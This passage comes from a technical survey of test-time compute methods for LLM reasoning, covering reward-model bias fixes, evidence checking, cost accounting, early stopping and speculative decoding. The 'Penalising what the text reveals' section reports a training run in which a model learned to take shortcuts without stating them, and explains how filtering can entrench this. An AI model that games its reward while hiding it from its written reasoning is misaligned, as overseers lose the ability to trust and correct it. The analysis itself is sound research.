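| Extra pairs, ordinary loss | 67.0 | 6.0 | 65.6 |
| Fewer pairs, pairwise loss | 61.1 | 7.1 | 67.0 |
| PRISM | 47.1 | 12.7 | 68.0 |

PRISM, which combined the extra data with the new loss, did more than either did alone. But the PRM also rejected three times as many correct steps. Agrawal and colleagues call this rise marginal, but their precision figures imply that about 86% of the steps in the benchmark are correct, so the share of all steps that the PRM misjudged rose from about 13% to about 18%.

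A scorer with a higher error rate can still be better for filtering, because false positives limit how accurate filtering can be. The ratio of the acceptance rate for correct steps to the rate for wrong steps rose from 1.38 to 1.85. In step rejection, wrongly discarding a correct step usually just means generating another draft, whereas a wrong step that passes stays in the prefix.

Before training, the program sorts the pairs by difficulty and discards those in which the PRM scores the wrong step higher than the correct one, because such pairs are hard to learn from. This works against the procedure's purpose, since the discarded pairs are the clearest examples of the bias that PRISM is meant to remove.

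Agrawal and colleagues also report gains in selection, of up to 33% in best-of-*n* and up to 22% in searches that the PRM guides step by step, though the MATH500 tests used only 100 problems. The best-of-*n* gains were especially large when a Llama model wrote the drafts. The PRM belongs to the Qwen family, so this fits the idea that scorers are least reliable on unfamiliar text.

Bharadwaj and colleagues applied a similar remedy to preference models. They rewrote rejected answers to add one unwanted feature, such as jargon, and trained the models to keep scoring the original chosen answers higher. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had not scored lists or flattery too highly to begin with, so the training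 overcorrected. Developers therefore need to compare a model's preferences with people's before training it to correct a bias.

### Checking claims against evidence

A second remedy is to have the scorer check the text against outside evidence. Kim and colleagues trained a process reward model (PRM) that reads each step along with the retrieved documents, writes a short explanation, and judges whether the step follows logically and whether the documents support it. Another language model, QwQ-32B, supplied the training labels.

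With this PRM, best-of-*n* did not get worse as the number of drafts grew. At 128 drafts, it was within 0.2 points of majority voting on two sets of questions and 4.9 points above it on HotpotQA. The PRM was more useful for weighting votes, with each draft's vote counting in proportion to its lowest step score. The table gives F1 scores with 128 drafts.

| Method | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
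|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 49.2 | 54.6 | 43.9 |
| Vote weighted by VersaPRM | 49.5 | 53.9 | 43.4 |
| Vote weighted by the new PRM | 50.8 | 59.5 | 46.5 |

The gains over voting were 1.6 to 4.9 points. The largest was on HotpotQA, which was one of the two sources of the PRM's training questions, so training on similar questions probably accounts for some of that gain. VersaPRM's scores did little harm as weights, even though its best-of-*n* results had dropped sharply at this number of drafts. When scores only weight the votes, a single overrated draft can't determine the answer, so voting provides some protection against a biased scorer.

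*Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) checks individual claims instead of whole drafts when answering questions about medical images. The program lists claims that the drafts make, such as which organ an image shows, and records which drafts assert or deny each one. A second model then checks selected claims against the image, and each result raises the scores of some drafts and lowers those of others. The program can run only a limited number of checks, so it chooses the ones most likely to change which draft scores highest. In the ideal case, where 16 drafts cover every combination of four yes-or-no claims and every check is accurate, four checks identify the right draft.

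The measured gains were far smaller. With 16 drafts per question, the method beat majority voting by 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points on four sets of questions, and for two of the sets the statistical interval included zero. On one set of 2,000 questions, the gain was 0.40 points, or eight questions, which is 0.6% of the 1,333 that voting got wrong. No draft was correct for 706 of those 1,333, but better selection could have fixed the other 627.

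The main problem seems to be the checks themselves, which help only if the checker can read the evidence reliably. Zhang and colleagues scored each kind of check by how well it separated right drafts from wrong ones, with 0.5 meaning no information. Asking the second model about a single claim scored between 0.50 and 0.54. At 0.54, a check changes a draft's odds of being right by a factor of only 1.17. Asking it to judge the whole answer scored between 0.61 and 0.72, so breaking answers into claims made the judgements less informative.

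### Penalising what the text reveals

A scorer that reads only the written reasoning can't penalize a fault that the text omits. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Because the penalty was applied during training, it changed how the model wrote, which filtering drafts at answering time doesn't do.

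Filtering can still raise the share of unstated shortcuts among the drafts it accepts. Suppose 20% of drafts contain a stated shortcut, 10% contain an unstated one and 70% contain none. If a scorer rejects every draft with a stated shortcut, the share with unstated shortcuts rises from 10% to 12.5%, while the total share with shortcuts falls from 30% to 12.5%. Training the generator on the accepted drafts, as in rejection-sampling fine-tuning, then builds the preference for unstated shortcuts into the model, and repeated rounds can strengthen it.

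## What the methods cost and when they are worth it

Most of the comparisons so far measure token use, which leaves out much of what a method requires. A full account also includes the computation needed to run the scorer, the time the user waits, the memory the drafts occupy, and the one-time work of labelling data and training a scorer.

### What to count

Token counts include rejected drafts but can leave out the scorer's computation. A model with $P$ parameters needs about $2P$ arithmetic operations to read or write a token. Uscidda and colleagues used a 1B generator and a 7B scorer in their LATTS tests, so the scorer did roughly seven times as much arithmetic as the generator, but their token counts don't include it.

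A language model reads text much faster than it writes it, because it can process a finished text all at once but has to write token by token. In Self-Step Rejection, the generator rereads each of its drafts to score it, which roughly doubles the arithmetic but adds much less to the running time. Xiong and colleagues took 1.26 hours to run Qwen3-14B on their test problems with the method, compared with 1.09 hours for a single pass.

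Generating drafts in parallel uses more tokens but adds little waiting time if some processors would otherwise be idle. On busy hardware, it adds waiting time too. Voting over eight solutions took Xiong and colleagues 8.81 hours, about eight times as long as a single pass. Sequential retries always add both tokens and waiting time, because each one starts only after the last has failed.

A program can shorten that wait by drafting several versions of a step at once. In a variant of LATTS, the generator writes a batch of drafts, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one if any passes. With a strict threshold of 0.99, batches of eight kept the number of rounds below twice the number of steps. Larger batches save more time but waste more drafts.

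Memory limits how many drafts can run in parallel, because the generator stores intermediate results for every token it is still using. Self-Step Rejection needs two sets of these results for a single solution, one for writing and one for scoring.

Training a scorer saves computing time overall only if the scorer is used enough. Self-Step Rejection took about 200 hours of training on one machine for each generator. If that machine had eight processors, which is typical, the method would have to be used on roughly 10,000 problems before its total computing time fell below that of voting over eight solutions.

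### How scorer calls can reverse a ranking

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared majority voting with best-of-*n* under a judge that writes critiques. The generator and the judge were the same size. If a critique is $\lambda$ times as long as a solution, then $S$ solutions with $V$ critiques each cost

$$C = S(1+\lambda V),$$

measured in solutions.

Suppose a solution takes 500 tokens and a critique takes 1,000, so $\lambda=2$. Voting over 64 solutions takes 32,000 tokens. Suppose the judge matches that accuracy with only 16 solutions but writes 32 critiques of each. The solutions take 8,000 tokens and the critiques take 512,000, so the judge uses about 16 times as many tokens as voting.

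Measurements showed a similar reversal. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH problems, a judge writing 32 critiques per solution matched voting with a quarter of the solutions, but the judge needed eight times as much compute as voting to match it. The factor is eight rather than 16, presumably because fewer critiques per solution were enough. The table gives compute as a multiple of what voting used.

| Generator and problems | Compute to match voting | Compute for the largest reported gain | Gain over voting |
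|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | Nearly double |

The judge is more accurate than voting at large budgets because voting stops improving, which happens at around 128 solutions for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH. The size of the judge's advantage is uncertain because the tests were small, with 128 problems for MATH and 30 for each AIME. A gain of 2.5% on AIME 2025 is less than one problem.

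The reversal depends on the critiques. A reward model that only reads each solution adds about one pass per solution if it is as large as the generator, and it takes far less time than that suggests.

### Token use of the main methods

The table lists how many tokens each method generates relative to a single pass. Ranges show variation across generators, except for power sampling, where the range comes from two ways of estimating the tokens generated for a 679-token solution.

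| Method | Token use | Left out of the figure | Compared at equal cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATTS | 1.11–1.14 | Separate scorer | No |
| Self-Step Rejection | 1.21–1.40 | Second reading of each draft | No |
| Forced longer reasoning | 1.36–2.08 | Nothing major | No |
| StepWiser | 1.56–2.40 | The judge's written analyses | No |
| Voting that stops early | 4.47–6.23 | Nothing major | No |
| Majority voting over 8 | 7.34–8.11 | Nothing major | Yes, in other studies |
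| Best-of-8 with a reward model | 7.34–8.11 | Scorer | No |
| Generator picks from its own 8 | 7.40–8.27 | Reading all eight solutions | Yes, in another study |
| Power sampling | 8.8–14.5 | Nothing major | Yes, in other studies |
| Particle filtering with 64 partial solutions | About 64 | Scorer | Equal generator work only |

Xiong and colleagues measured all of these except StepWiser, power sampling and particle filtering, using the same three reasoning models. Each method used a different amount of compute, so the results don't show how the methods would compare with equal compute. For example, they don't show how Self-Step Rejection would do if it also used eight passes and combined several filtered solutions by a vote.

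Some studies compare pairs of methods at equal compute or token counts. Singhi and colleagues matched total compute. Mirzaei matched total tokens between voting and self-selection, and Theodoropoulos and colleagues matched them between one power-sampling chain and several. Puri and colleagues gave particle filtering and best-of-*n* the same number of solutions but did not count the compute used by the scorer, which particle filtering calls at every step.

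The multipliers are also imprecise. Eight independent solutions should on average use eight times the tokens of a single pass, but the figure for gpt-oss-20b is 7.34, so the single pass used as the baseline was about 9% longer than average for that model. Relative to an average pass, Self-Step Rejection would have used about 1.40 times the tokens, not the reported 1.28.

### Dividing a budget

With a judge that writes critiques, a developer has to choose between more solutions and more critiques of each. Too few solutions may not include a correct one, and too few critiques may fail to identify it. Singhi and colleagues varied both numbers for Llama-3.1-8B and found that the best choices grew with compute $C$ roughly as

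$$S \propto C^{0.57}, \qquad V \propto C^{0.39}.$$

A developer with a hundred times the compute should generate about 14 times as many solutions and six times as many critiques of each.

The best method also varies with problem difficulty. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) sorted MATH problems into five levels by how often a PaLM 2 model solved them. On the two easiest levels, beam search guided by a process reward model (PRM) got worse as its compute budget grew, apparently because it exploited the PRM's mistakes. On the next two levels it beat best-of-*n*, and on the hardest level no method helped much. For a model trained to revise its answers, a single chain of revisions worked best on easy problems, while a mix of revisions and fresh attempts worked best on harder ones.

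Choosing the best method for each difficulty level matched or nearly matched best-of-*n* with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example 16 solutions instead of 64. But the researchers estimated each problem's difficulty from 2,048 sampled solutions, 32 times as many as best-of-64 uses, and did not count them in the compute. The method therefore saves compute only if a difficulty estimate that requires much less of it works nearly as well.

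Iyengar's planner chooses its settings using a small sample of problems with known answers, so it doesn't have to estimate the difficulty of each new problem. It generates up to a few dozen drafts for each problem in the sample and records which drafts are correct and which the verifier accepts. It then fits the success formula for imperfect verifiers to these data, predicts the result of every combination of generators, drafts and verifier calls within the budget, and chooses the best. In the main tests, the planner used half the problems in each set as the sample and was tested on the other half.

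The planner came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. The table shows the largest average loss for each rule in the main tests.

| Fixed rule | Largest loss (points) | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model with the best accuracy per unit of cost | 20.7 | MATH |
| Split drafts evenly among models | 16.7 | MATH |
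| Use the strongest model | 12.7 | MATH |
| Adapted version of Singhi and colleagues' exponents | 12.0 | MATH |
| Always use nine judge calls per draft | 3.8 | GPQA |
| Use no verifier | 3.6 | Software repair |
| Accept repairs that score at least 0.5 | 2.6 | Software repair |
| Always use one judge call per draft | 2.6 | GPQA |

Two of the MATH losses make simple rules look worse than they are. At the smallest budgets, a single solution from Llama-3-70B exceeded the budget, so the strongest-model rule and the adapted exponents returned nothing. The planner instead sampled three solutions from the 8B model, as any sensible developer would have, and solved 36% of the problems. When the only choice was between solutions and judge calls, the adapted exponents lost just 0.05 points on MATH500 and 1.2 on GPQA.

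The planner's range also depends on using a suitable model of the verifier. On software repair, a version that assumed the verifier was equally reliable on every issue lost 2.4 points, nearly as much as the fixed threshold did. A version that automatically chose between two models lost 0.6 points.

The planner can choose well even with inaccurate forecasts, because an error that affects every option equally leaves their order unchanged. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, its largest forecasting errors averaged 3.2 to 8.5 points, depending on the budget, but its choices lost only 0.2 to 1.2 points. The main practical burden is the pilot, which for CodeContests required 32 programs for each of 70 problems, or 2,240 per model, all checked against reliable tests.

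### Stopping when answers agree

A vote over a fixed number of solutions wastes compute on problems where the outcome is clear early. Early-stopping self-consistency, a method from 2024, draws solutions in small groups and stops as soon as all the answers in a group agree. If the generator gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, drawing pairs up to a limit of eight solutions takes 3.6 solutions on average. This returns the right answer 68% of the time, compared with 71% for a full vote over eight.

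Xiong and colleagues tested this method with groups of two. It used 45% fewer tokens than voting over eight solutions on Qwen3-14B, 36% fewer on gpt-oss-20b and 23% fewer on R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points on Qwen3-14B, but fell by 0.5 points on gpt-oss-20b and 1.7 points on R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The saving was smallest on the weakest of the three models, probably because its answers agreed less often.

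When a verifier only passes or fails drafts, stopping at the first draft that passes is as good as picking at random from all that pass. Iyengar simulated this rule on CodeContests, where it gave about the same success rate while using 5% to 25% less compute, with the largest reduction at the largest budget. Using the saved compute on unsolved problems raised the success rate by an average of 0.56 points.

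### Rejecting a half-written step

*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to generate fewer tokens in each step of a beam search. The generator writes only the first $\tau$ tokens of each candidate step, a PRM scores these fragments, and the generator finishes only the highest-scoring ones. Fragments need little memory, so the generator can also write more of them at once.

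The method works only if the score of a fragment predicts the score of the full step. In a simple model where the step's score is the sum of independent contributions from its $L$ tokens, the correlation between the two is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau}{L}}.$$

By this formula, reaching a correlation of 0.8 requires the first 64% of the step, which would leave little computation to save. Halfway through a step, the formula gives a correlation of 0.71, but two real PRMs reached about 0.79 and 0.85. The correlation exceeded 0.9 after 64 tokens.

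Cheshmi and colleagues report using 1.4 to 9 times less compute without losing accuracy, but their detailed results on MATH500 are mixed. Each cell shows percentage accuracy, then total compute in units of $10^{18}$ operations.

| Generator | Candidates per step | Ordinary search | Rejection after 64 tokens | Rejection after 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | 46.2; 5.0 | 42.0; 1.5 | 45.5; 0.6 |
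| Llama-3.2-3B | 8 | 48.0; 27.5 | 43.2; 8.7 | 46.8; 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 | 51.4; 202 | 51.2; 185 | 51.3; 139 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4 | 51.7; 14.0 | 53.9; 2.1 | 55.2; 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64 | 58.8; 536 | 59.3; 263 | 66.1; 195 |

In small searches with Llama, eight candidates with rejection after 64 tokens took more compute than four without early rejection and were three percentage points less accurate. Rejecting after 128 tokens reversed this, reaching 46.8% accuracy with 3.2 units of compute, compared with 46.2% and 5.0 units without early rejection.

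Later rejection used less compute, which is odd because the generator writes more of each rejected step. Cheshmi and colleagues explain that bad steps can be identified more reliably from a longer fragment, so the search uses less compute continuing from them. They attribute Qwen's gains in accuracy to its long, exploratory reasoning, in which many weak steps are easy to discard. That may explain some of the seven-point gain in the last row, but the finding that a shortcut beats the full search by so much needs replication.

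### Letting a small model write the drafts

Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by having a small one propose the next few tokens. The large model checks them all at once and accepts each with probability $\min(1,\ p_{\text{large}}/p_{\text{small}})$. With a suitable rule for replacing rejected tokens, the output has exactly the same distribution as text sampled from the large model alone.

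*Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies speculative decoding to whole reasoning steps. A small model drafts a step, a reward model scores it, and a large model writes the step instead if the score is too low. The output no longer follows the large model's distribution, so its quality depends on the reward model. *Don't Overthink It* (2025), a survey of efficient reasoning, describes a related method in which the small model writes several complete chains of reasoning and the large one picks the best or starts again.

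If the small model uses a fraction $c$ of the large model's compute per step and the scorer accepts a share $a$ of the small model's drafts, the average compute per step is $c + (1-a)$ of the large model's, plus scoring. With $c=0.1$ and $a=0.6$, that is half the large model's compute, plus scoring. At the same $c$, the method uses more compute than the large model alone if the scorer accepts less than 10% of the drafts.

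SpecSearch (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Accelerating Large Language Model Reasoning via Speculative Search*) uses this approach in beam search. A fixed threshold for rejecting drafts would work poorly because even the large model's scores tend to fall as a solution goes on. After every step, SpecSearch therefore sets the threshold to 90% of its old value plus 10% of a recent estimate of the large model's scores. If the threshold is 0.80 and the new estimate is 0.60, the next threshold is 0.78.

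With Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 72 billion parameters, SpecSearch took 82 seconds per problem on 100 MATH problems. Beam search took 276 seconds with the large model alone and 142 with ordinary speculative decoding. Accuracy was 87% for SpecSearch and for the large model alone, and 88% with speculative decoding. On 100 GSM8K problems, SpecSearch took 48 seconds per problem, compared with 138 for the large model alone and 69 with speculative decoding, but it solved one problem fewer than either. Wang and colleagues attribute this loss mainly to misleading steps that the process reward model scored highly.

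The choice of what to reject seems to matter. On 50 MATH problems, SpecSearch solved 88%, while versions with a fixed threshold or random rejection solved 80%, a difference of only four problems. The speed-ups are relative to a slow method, and SpecSearch is still slow at more than a minute per problem. The tests also don't compare it with a single pass by the large model.

### A stronger model or longer reasoning

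A small model with enough filtering can outperform a much larger one. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1B model beat a 405B model on MATH500, and that a 7B model beat DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 on both MATH500 and AIME 2024. The best search method varied with the generator, the process reward model (PRM) and the difficulty of the problem. These results depend on a strong PRM for mathematics, and most other subjects lack a comparable one.

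Snell and colleagues compared filtering with a model about 14 times as large, and included the cost of training both. Suppose training the small model takes $X$ operations and answering all its users' questions once takes $Y$. A model $M$ times as large needs about $M(X+Y)$ in total. For the same total, the small model can spend

$$M + (M-1)\frac{X}{Y}$$

times its ordinary compute on each question. With $M=14$, that is 27 passes if training and answering cost the same, 144 if training costs ten times as much, and about 15 if answering does. For a developer choosing between two models that already exist, training costs don't matter, and the fair comparison is 14 passes.

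In tests, filtering a smaller model's drafts was often a better use of compute than running a larger model on easy and intermediate problems, but the larger model was better on the hardest ones. This is consistent with the limits of coverage, since filtering can only select a correct draft if the model produces one.

The best choice of model can also depend on pricing. On CodeContests, Iyengar found that always using the strongest model was the best policy if the price per token was the same for all models or grew with the square root of their size. If the price grew faster than that, this policy lost about 0.9 points.

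The other alternative is longer reasoning. The simplest way to get it from an existing model is budget forcing, in which a program prompts the model to continue when it would otherwise stop. In Xiong and colleagues' tests on three models, budget forcing changed accuracy by −0.9, −2.1 and +2.8 points, about the same as random rejection, while using 1.36 to 2.08 times the tokens. Self-Step Rejection gained more on all three models and used fewer tokens. However, forcing a model past its natural stopping point is a crude test of longer reasoning and provides little evidence about models trained to reason for longer.

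Where forced reasoning does help, the choice between it and voting over several shorter solutions depends on whether tokens or time matter more. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, tested s1.1-32B, a model trained for use with budget forcing, on MATH500. Extending one solution, up to 8,192 tokens, reached a given accuracy with fewer tokens than voting. But voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times as fast, because the model wrote the solutions in parallel.
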